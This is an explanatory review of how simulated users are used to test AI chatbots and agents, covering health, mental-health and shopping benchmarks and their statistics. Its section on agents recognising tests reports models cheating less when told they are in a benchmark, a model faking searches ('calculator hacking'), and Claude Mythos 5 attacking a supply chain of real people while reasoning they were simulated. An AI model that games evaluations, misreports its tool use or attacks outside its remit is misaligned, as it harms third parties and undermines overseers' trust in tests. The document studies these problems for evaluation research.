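Spring Health has used VERA-MH to improve its own mental-health AI. After an early round of testing, the company changed the guidance its AI gives people while they wait for human help. Spring Health reports that this change raised the AI's score, which it now puts at 82 out of 100, higher than the scores of the general-purpose chatbots.

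This is a sensible way to use simulated users, but the comparison isn't fair. The company helped write the test and then adjusted its product to do better on it, while the other chatbots' developers may never have tried. Belli and colleagues themselves warn that developers can fit a system to the published profiles. A fairer comparison would use new profiles, written by outsiders, that no developer had seen.

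### Do the tests agree?

| | MATRIX | DischargeBench | VERA-MH (early version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's task | Take a medical history | Explain discharge instructions | Respond to possible suicide risk |
| What varies between users | What the patient does | Personality, literacy, education, recall | Suicide risk, disclosure, background |
| Conversations | 2,100 | 12,800 | 90 |
| Model playing the user | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 3 |
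| Simulator's own faults | No rate for the 2,100 | 6.3% of sessions stopped for breaking character | Disclosure as intended in 36.5% of ratings |

The tests differ on which user traits cause trouble, partly because they measure mostly different traits. MATRIX gives every patient a similar manner, and VERA-MH's published results compare chatbots and kinds of failure, not kinds of user. Only DischargeBench and the antidepressant study compare kinds of user, and their results seem to conflict. Distrustful patients got the worst results in DischargeBench, whereas hostile patients did no worse than cooperative ones with the antidepressant aid.

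This is probably because the two agents had different tasks. The antidepressant aid needed patients to provide facts, which the hostile patients did, while the discharge agent needed patients to accept facts, which distrustful patients won't do. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a trait that was harmless in one test will be harmless for an agent with a different task.

The results also cannot be combined into a ranking of models. GPT-4o is the only agent in both MATRIX and the early VERA-MH study, and DischargeBench shares no agents with either. The MATRIX models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current products.

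The tests also differ in how fully they report the simulator's own faults. Lim and colleagues give no rate for their 2,100 conversations. Bentley and colleagues found that the simulated user refused to play its role in one of their 90 conversations and often missed the intended level of disclosure. The DischargeBench count covers all 12,800 sessions. The orchestrator stopped 6.3% of them because the patient broke character, but it missed some faults. A later search found that the patient had revealed that it was an AI in another 3.0% of the completed sessions. This happened most often when GPT-5.5 was the agent, in 7.6% of its completed sessions. These sessions still counted towards the scores. The same model played the patient every time, so the differences between agents must come partly from how each agent talked to it, although Jang and colleagues treat the breaks as the patient's fault,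 not the agent's.

The strongest results are recurring failures. In MATRIX, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each failed about 70% of the conversations in which a simulated patient reported an emergency symptom that the agent had instructions for. Real patients could plausibly report such symptoms, so if the transcripts show dangerous replies, the developers have something to fix, even if the situation is rare.

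When one model plays all the users, agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it looks. All eight DischargeBench agents did worst with distrustful patients, but Llama-3.3-70B played every patient, so these aren't eight independent findings. If Llama exaggerates distrust, all eight scores will drop together.

None of the overall scores estimates how often an agent will fail in use, because the designers chose the mix of simulated users. One in five DischargeBench patients is distrustful, and 90% of the current VERA-MH profiles carry some suicide risk. Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT, but those people are a small fraction of its users. Even among people at risk, the VERA-MH mix may be wrong, because the researchers assigned traits such as isolation and past suicidal thoughts independently, as in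 the PayPal scheme.

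## Simulated conversations compared with records of real ones

A test with simulated users is informative about real users only if the two behave alike. Researchers check this against records of real conversations in two main ways. They test whether readers can tell a single simulated conversation from a real one, and they compare a group of simulated users with a group of real users to see whether both vary in the same ways and to the same degree.

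A simulator can pass the first check, because each transcript looks real on its own, and fail the second, because the set lacks the variety of real users. Suppose it plays the man with the sore back so convincingly that nobody could tell him from a real patient, but gives every other user the same manner. None of them panics, argues or pastes in a list of medicines, so testers can't learn how the agent treats people who do.

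Even a perfect reader would have trouble noticing. Suppose that one real user in ten is angry, and that a simulator imitates the other nine perfectly but never writes an angry one. A reader who sees equal numbers of real and simulated conversations can do no better than to call the angry ones real and all the rest simulated. That gets every simulated conversation right but only 10% of the real ones, for an accuracy of 55%. In general,

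highest possible accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

where d is the largest difference between the two sets in the share of conversations with any given property. Here the property is anger and d is 0.10. So even when readers do little better than guessing, the simulator may be leaving out a whole kind of user.

Neither check shows whether an agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with people (outcome calibration). Testing that requires experiments in which both work with the agent on the same tasks, like those Zhou and colleagues used for their User-Sim Index.

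### Patients that readers could barely tell from real ones

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a patient simulator with separate layers for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. The George Mason scheme has no layer for emotion, and classes anxiety as a way of speaking and hostility as a way of behaving. With a separate layer, a developer could make a simulated patient frightened and then choose whether he asks for reassurance or plays down his symptoms.

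Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. If they saw equal numbers of each and missed no clues, the difference, d, would be 0.10. People do miss clues, so the true difference is probably larger.

The team then used five patient personae to test how well four language models judge the urgency of a case, and clinicians graded 1,164 cases. The patient's communication style could significantly change the triage outcome. This supports the main finding of the antidepressant study, using a different task and a simulator that researchers had compared with real patients. It also suggests that the problem isn't limited to systems that have to match everyday words to a database.

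The size of the effect for real patients of each kind is less certain, because an average grader accuracy of 55% is possible even if one persona was unconvincing. Graders who guessed on four personae, and so were right half the time, but were right 75% of the time on the fifth would still average 55%. Each persona therefore needs its own realism check. Most of the researchers in Matos et al. work at Verily Health, which has its own health assistant, so a check by an outside team would be more convincing.

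### Many personas from a few people

A large number of profiles doesn't guarantee a wide range of users. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 1,584 personas built from the chat histories of 22 people for a test of long-term mental-health support. Each person uploaded at least six months of conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, and the researchers combined each history with two levels of health literacy, six everyday tones and six tones for discussing health (22 × 2 × 6 × 6).

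Those 1,584 personas draw on the life histories of only 22 people. All 22 regularly discussed their everyday lives with a chatbot and had already asked one about their health, so none of them can represent a first-time user. Because every history is combined with every tone, each tone also has the same share of the personas, regardless of how common it is among real users.

The researchers' method of checking the messages is worth copying. Reviewers rated whether each message was faithful to its persona, without knowing that some were real messages from the person the persona was based on. The real messages provide a baseline, since people sometimes write out of character. If reviewers reject 10% of the real messages, a simulator with the same rejection rate is doing as well as the person it imitates.

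### How a simulated user reacts to a worse agent

A record shows how people reacted to the agent they used, but a developer needs to know how they would react to a new one. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe a way to test whether a simulator can predict those reactions. With colleagues at Google, they collected more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. They secretly sent some participants to a helpful assistant and others to one designed to misread keywords, drift off the subject and search badly. Participants then reviewed the conversation and reported how satisfied, frustrated and likely to buy they had been at each turn.

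For the test, the researchers train a simulator only on conversations with the good assistant and then have it talk to the bad one. The simulator should become frustrated, as the people did, if it has learned how people behave, but it will stay pleasant if it has only learned to repeat pleasant conversations. Meshi and Goldman call this counterfactual validation.

The team compared three simulators, running each in 300 conversations with the good assistant and 300 with the bad one. The first had only written instructions, and it stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The second also received similar examples from real conversations at each turn, and the third was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model trained on the transcripts. With the bad assistant, the second and third showed noticeably more frustration and rejected more recommendations, although their examples and training data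 included no conversations with it.

This finding is a reason for caution about tests such as MATRIX and DischargeBench, in which a general-purpose model follows written instructions. A simulated patient who puts up with repeated misunderstandings gives the agent more chances to recover than a real patient might. The finding is also evidence that old records can help to test a new agent, at least when the new agent does the same job badly. An agent that does a different job would be a harder test of this use of old records.

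The two simulators that used real conversations also came closer to people in how much they wrote and how often they accepted a recommendation, though the differences were still statistically significant. But when the researchers trained a program to tell real conversations from simulated ones, it identified nearly all the simulated ones. Flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking distinguished even the best simulator's conversations from real ones.

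This result looks like the opposite of Matos and colleagues' 55%. The simulators were different, but so were the readers. A program trained on many real and simulated examples can detect small regularities that a person wouldn't notice. These regularities matter only if they could change what the agent does. Flawless grammar could, because it may make a message easier for the agent to interpret.

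The human conversations are also an imperfect benchmark, because the shoppers were paid contractors who knew they were using a prototype that might work badly. Someone who needs a coat by Friday would probably give up sooner, so a simulator that matched these contractors exactly could still be too patient.

People and simulated users also differ in how they approach a task. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of learning. Except when choosing gifts, simulated users were more likely to ask for a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work through the task step by step. A user who asks for everything at once gives the agent fewer chances to lose track. The two groups also differed in engagement, feedback and language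 style, among other things, but GPT-4o rated the conversations as similarly useful for both groups.

The people had 79 tasks and talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users had 22 tasks and talked only to GPT models. Some of the differences between the two groups may therefore come from the tasks or the assistants.

### Depressed patients who improve too quickly

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with depression to human patients at three levels: single messages, whole conversations and the group as a whole. The study tested seven language models in each of two patient-simulation frameworks designed for training counsellors.

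To measure progress, a language model labels each patient message as stuck on the problem, in transition, showing change, or filler. At each of the first 16 turns, the researchers work out what share of the messages has each label, and compare the simulated patients' shares (ψ) with the human patients' shares (r):

d = [JSD(ψ₁, r₁) + JSD(ψ₂, r₂) + … + JSD(ψ₁₆, r₁₆)] / 16

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they become more different. To score well, a simulator has to get the average over the whole conversation right and also make its patients change at the right time.

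The simulated patients moved on from their problems much too early, by about the third turn, whereas over 40% of the human patients remained stuck throughout the first 16 turns. The simulated patients' moods also went from negative to positive within a few messages, while the human patients' moods were more neutral and more varied. If simulated patients improve almost regardless of what the counsellor says, a chatbot tested on them will look more helpful than it is.

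The simulated patients also wrote messages that were too long, used a wider vocabulary than the human patients and differed less from one another. The extra length makes other comparisons misleading. Hoang and colleagues counted signs of depression such as hesitations, hopeless words and absolute terms like "always" and "never". A larger share of the simulated patients' messages contained at least one sign, because longer messages have more room for one, but the signs were less frequent per thousand words or word fragments. Whether the simulated patients sound more or less depressed than the human patients therefore depends on which measure a developer uses.

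The turn-by-turn measure may not show whether the same patients stay stuck throughout a conversation. If 40% of patients are stuck at each turn, they may be the same people every time, or everyone may get stuck from time to time. Both groups would get the same score, but a safety test needs patients who never get better, and only the first group contains them. A developer has to follow each patient through the conversation to find out whether a group includes such patients.

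The benchmark's ranking of simulators agreed closely with the preferences of 20 mental-health professionals (κ = 0.82), which makes it more trustworthy than a judge model's general impression of realism. The reference conversations are weaker because they come from crowd workers and actors, since privacy and ethical limits prevent the use of real clinical conversations. A language model also played the counsellor in the simulated conversations, so the quick improvement may partly be a response to that model. Hoang and colleagues got the same findings with a second counsellor model, which makes this less likely.

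The choice of framework affected realism more than model size did, and some smaller models came closer to the human patients than larger ones. If simulated users seem unrealistic, rewriting their instructions is therefore a better first step than paying for a bigger model.

### Actors as stand-ins for patients

Privacy also limits which conversations about physical illness researchers can use as a reference. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 21 interviews about respiratory illness in which people acted as the patients. They gave the clinician's side of each interview to ten language models, one line at a time, and compared their replies with the actors' replies to the same lines. This gave 1,095 pairs of lines and replies.

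The actors' replies averaged 12.9 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.2) and GPT-4o (11.8) came close, but Llama-3.3-70B averaged 38.9 and Mixtral-8x7B 89.7. Llama-3.3-70B also played every patient in MATRIX and DischargeBench. It may have written less there because the instructions were different and, in MATRIX, called for short replies. A developer should still measure the length of its replies before using it.

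All ten models used a more varied vocabulary than the actors and fewer words like "um" and "well". They also kept more closely to the clinician's last question. On one measure of similarity between question and reply, the actors scored 0.60 and the models 0.67 to 0.73. Taking a medical history is easier when the patient always answers the question. Real patients stray from it, so an agent has to notice when they haven't answered.

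No model came closest to the actors on every measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, was among the best at matching the actors' meaning, but its replies were longer than theirs. Changing the temperature barely affected how closely the models matched that meaning.

Actors played the patients in these transcripts, so a close match shows that a simulator talks like someone playing a patient. An actor knows the case, isn't in pain and has no embarrassing symptom to hide. The interviews were also spoken, and people typing to a chatbot rarely write "um". Adjusting a simulator to match the actors could therefore make it less like the chatbot's users.

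### Replaying real conversations to a new model

A developer who already has a product can test a new model on real users' messages without simulating anyone. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how they do this at OpenAI. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. They later test the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations with the released model.

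OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews, alongside targeted evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The method avoids the mismatch in ThReadMed-QA because the conversation ends once the new model replies, so no later message can be out of place.

Williams and colleagues tested replay on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 comparisons, all covering disallowed content such as sexual material, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), though with so few comparisons the 95% interval runs from about 64% to almost 100%. Tests using prompts that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models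 misbehave were correct in 7 of the 13. For changes of the same size across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay's accuracy was 84%.

The forecast rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. GPT-5.4's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test setup and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

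A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model, did about as well overall for GPT-5.4. Replay was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, however, it was more accurate for 8. Replay is therefore most useful when the new model behaves differently from the previous one, although a developer can't know in advance whether it will.

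Replay can't show what the user would do next. If the new chatbot asks the man with the sore back which heart pill he takes, the record contains no answer. All the replies before the cut also come from the old chatbot. If it told him that ibuprofen is fine, the test shows whether the new chatbot corrects that mistake, but not whether it would have made it.

In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, possibly because their graders look for misbehaviour in a single reply. The finding is less reassuring for failures that build up gradually, such as those in Jamil and Schmitt's scripts. A developer worried about those could start from the opening of a real conversation and let a simulated user continue it.

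A hospital launching its first chatbot has no conversations to replay. Public records of other chatbots' conversations are a partial substitute. Replaying conversations from WildChat instead of recent ChatGPT traffic raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the method correctly predicted in 63.9% of cases which of two models would misbehave more often. WildChat would probably match a hospital's conversations less closely than it matched ChatGPT's, because its users weren't patients asking about discharge instructions.

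Replaying recorded conversations is also a poor way to find rare but serious failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Simulated users are better suited to finding these failures because a developer can create the dangerous situation on purpose.

Testing agents that use tools is risky because an untested model could change real records and cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial on its employees' coding sessions, another model compared real and simulated continuations and mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.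 A customer-service developer would need to give the simulating model similar access to copies of orders and accounts.

### When the agent recognises the test

Another advantage of replay is that the agent has little reason to suspect it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
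| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The agent's reasoning mentions that someone may be testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The agent reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first row shows what a model can work out when asked, which is more than it usually considers unprompted. Real conversations score above zero because some users try out the model's abilities or ask for help with school assignments. The ordinary evaluations were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. They didn't include simulated patients, but a model could also recognize a simulated patient by long, tidy messages that always answer the question.

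Newer models often consider that they might be in a test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits. Signals inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

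An agent that recognises a test may work out what the test rewards and behave better than usual. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

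An agent can also do worse in a test because it misjudges what the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. For example, a health chatbot that thinks it is being tested on medical knowledge might give a complete answer straight away when it should first ask about the heart pill.

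Developers can check whether an agent's recognition of a test distorts the results by running the same profiles with and without a sentence that states the purpose of the test. If the failure rate hardly changes, the distortion is probably small. They can also give a separate model a mixture of real and simulated transcripts and ask it which are tests, as Williams and colleagues did. It is less reliable to compare conversations in which the agent mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, because the most artificial conversations may also be easier or harder for other reasons.

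Developers should take a dangerous reply seriously even if the agent thought the user was simulated, because agents sometimes think this about real people. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

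## Experiments that put people and simulated users through the same tasks

Three teams have given people and simulated users the same tasks with the same agent and compared the outcomes. One team studied medical advice, and the other two used the customer-service tasks in τ-bench.

### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in written scenarios from a set of ten. One described a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the conditions that would count as relevant. Participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except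 for a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and, in a separate test, to simulated patients who consulted the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
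| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of their conversations with people, so part of the loss came before the models' advice and part came after. In 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, 16 people left out important information at first, and only seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. Two people gave GPT-4o similar descriptions of the same brain haemorrhage, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. People also had trouble choosing from what the models offered. About 34% of the conditions the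 models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in people's final answers.

Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to play all the simulated patients. In a short prompt, they told it that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday words, keep its messages reasonably short and not invent symptoms. It received the scenario and both questions, consulted one of the three models and then answered. They ran each pairing of scenario and model ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

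These simulated patients reproduced only part of the drop in accuracy seen with people. Accuracy at naming a condition was about 34 percentage points lower with simulated patients than with the models alone, and at least 60 points lower with people. Accuracy at choosing a course of action did not fall with simulated patients, but it fell by at least 12 points with people. A developer who had run only the simulation would have greatly overestimated how useful the models were. Finding that a search engine worked better also required a control group of people.

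The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one, so running a pairing ten times was much like running it once. The reported result of 57.3% has a margin of error of ±5.6 points, which assumes that the 300 conversations are independent. That margin is too narrow for predicting how simulated patients would do with other scenarios. If there are only about 30 independent results, it is closer to 18 points.

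A simulator that gets the overall success rate wrong could still be useful if its scores are lower on the scenarios that people find harder. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting people's scores on each scenario from the simulated patients' scores. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 ± 0.25 for GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored about 10 points higher. The researchers call the simulated scores weakly predictive.

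But a shallow slope can go with a fairly strong correlation. The simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, so the line would be shallow even if the simulated patients ranked the scenarios well. The paper doesn't give correlation coefficients, but they can be worked out from the slopes. With ten scenarios,

r = t / √(t² + 8)

where t is the slope divided by its standard error. If the margins are 95% intervals, t is about 3.05 for GPT-4o and r is about 0.73. The same calculation gives about 0.63 for Llama 3 and 0.39 for Command R+. Ten scenarios are too few to pin these down, but the simulated patients seem to have had some idea of which scenarios would lead people to the wrong service. They had none about which conditions people would fail to name. There the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

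The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. No one seems to have repeated the study with newer models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. A model that asks more questions should help people who leave out a symptom, but it may not help those who receive the right answer and don't recognise it. The simulator is just as old, and its prompt gave no patient profile beyond the scenario, so a more carefully built simulated patient might have matched people more closely.

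### Shopping tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used the shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first changed only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This range of nearly nine points is as large as many differences between competing agents, but its exact size is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the tasks during training, since τ-bench has been public since 2024.

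People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. Each person did four tasks, and most groups had about 40 people. To compare the results, Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

At each level, h is the agent's success rate with people, s is its success rate with simulated users, and w is the level's share of the conversations with people. The error is 0 if the two rates match at every level.

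The average success rates hide most of the disagreement between simulated users and people. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six success rates with simulated users (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the simulated average was 50% by design. With US participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points less. The differences were larger on individual groups of tasks. Where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. These errors have opposite signs, so they largely cancel in the average. The calibration error, which is calculated without regard to sign, is 15.1 points.

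### How much of the error comes from sorting the tasks

Some of that error would appear even if simulated users behaved exactly like people. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with simulated users, sorted the tasks into levels by success rate, and then used those levels as the simulated success rates. Five runs are too few to measure a single task accurately. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the task will go into the 0% level. When people then try the task, the agent succeeds 20% of the time, so the simulated users wrongly appear to be too hard on the agent. Other tasks reach the 100% level by luck, which makes simulated users appear too easy.

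The size of this effect depends on the tasks' true success rates, which nobody knows. If those rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected success rate of (k + 1)/7 in new runs. That is 14% for a task that failed all five runs and 86% for one that passed all five. A perfect simulator would then have a calibration error of about 8.6 points. If the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails most tasks, the error is closer to 5 points.

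So sorting could explain a third to a half or more of the 15.1 points. It could account for up to half of the error on the hardest tasks, where 14 of the 30.8 points might be luck. It can't explain much of the error at the 60% level, where the expected rate in new runs is 57% and people got 39.0%. But that level has only three tasks, and one unusual task could be the cause.

The same problem affects a follow-up test. When the researchers told the simulated user to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, which they take as evidence that difficulty depends on the prompt. If success rates are evenly spread, though, repeating the five runs without changing anything would also be expected to move about 11 tasks.

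Developers can avoid this by using one set of runs to sort the tasks and another to measure the simulated success rate. Zhou and colleagues came close to this separation by setting each task's difficulty from the agent's average success across all 31 simulators, so chance results from any one simulator had little effect.

### Differences by dialect and age

The US participants described themselves as White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded less often with the AAVE speakers in every age group.

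| | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

Both groups had tasks from the same pool, so the difference in success can't have come from sorting tasks by group. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people.

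The difference in calibration error partly follows from the difference in success rates. Every group was compared with the same simulated conversations, in which the agent succeeded 50% of the time. Since the agent's average with AAVE speakers was 10.6 points below that, their calibration error had to be at least about 10.6. Each age group's calibration error is also unreliable on its own, because a group of 40 people supplies about 27 conversations at each level, and chance alone would produce an error of around 7 points.

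The simulation produced a single success rate for all users. That rate was almost exactly right on average for speakers of Standard American English but much too high for AAVE speakers, and a developer could not have seen the difference from the simulated results.

It is less clear why the agent did worse with AAVE speakers. It took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of their conversations, compared with 25.2% for the other group. Yet the two groups' messages were about equally long and polite. Someone would have to read the transcripts to find out whether the agent misunderstood the dialect. The groups also differed in race, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between them.

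Among participants aged 18–34, success was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. The researchers also tried giving the simulated user a local name and city. Calibration improved by 7.9 points for India, hardly changed for Nigeria and worsened by 8.6 points for Kenya. They sorted the tasks again for each version, using five new runs, so much of the change could be due to chance.

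### Who caused the failures

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. The user was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones, and the rest had shared or other causes. A developer who used only simulated failures to fix the agent would mostly work on execution errors and could miss the misunderstandings that make conversations with people fail.

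But some of the human errors probably come from the experiment itself. In one task, the customer's card can't cover an order. Participants must ask about splitting the payment, then about cancelling the most expensive item, then about switching everything to cheaper versions, and finally about cancelling the order. A participant who skips a step fails the task, whereas a real customer has no instructions to misread and can simply choose something else if they forget a fallback plan. The 62.2% would probably be lower in a real shop, but some of these errors would remain, because real customers also leave out facts and misread what the agent tells them.

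The role-play could also contribute to the dialect gap, because a group that found it harder to follow would succeed less often even if the agent understood every word.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. Their 451 US participants and 31 simulators covered all 165 τ-bench tasks, and the participants also filled in a survey about the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

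The researchers built the User-Sim Index to measure, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely a simulator resembles people. It averages six scores. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how the user gives information, how the user asks for or expresses clarity, and how the user reacts to errors. The fifth is 100 × (1 − calibration error), with the error expressed as a fraction. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

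The behavioural scores come from counting features of the messages and comparing each count with the human figure, using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of people's. The score is twice the smaller percentage divided by the sum of the two, multiplied by 100, so GPT-4o scored 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6 for politeness. It scored only 6.7 for very short messages of up to three words, which made up 1.0% of its messages and 29.0% of people's.

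The formula depends on the ratio between the two figures, so a small difference in something rare can lower the score as much as a large difference in something common. If people do something in 1% of messages and the simulator never does it, the score is 0. Because the counts are averages over all users, a simulator can still score well even if its customers all behave alike.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0. Comparing separate groups of people with each other in the same way gave an index of 92.7. The table also shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a low index but matched people's success rates best.

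| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, and outcome calibration for less than 4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people, although it behaved much less like a person. The comparison slightly favours the simulators, because their success rates average three runs of each task while each group of people had one conversation per task. Still, the index is a poor guide to outcome calibration. Developers should choose a simulator by its calibration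 error if they want to estimate a success rate, and by its behavioural scores if they want realistic transcripts. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts of the index separately.

The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which it classified the participant as having followed the instructions and answered the survey carefully. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including six that one of the researchers would have kept. The screening affects what "success" means in this experiment because it removes careless participants and may also remove the confused or impatient customers that simulators are worst at imitating.

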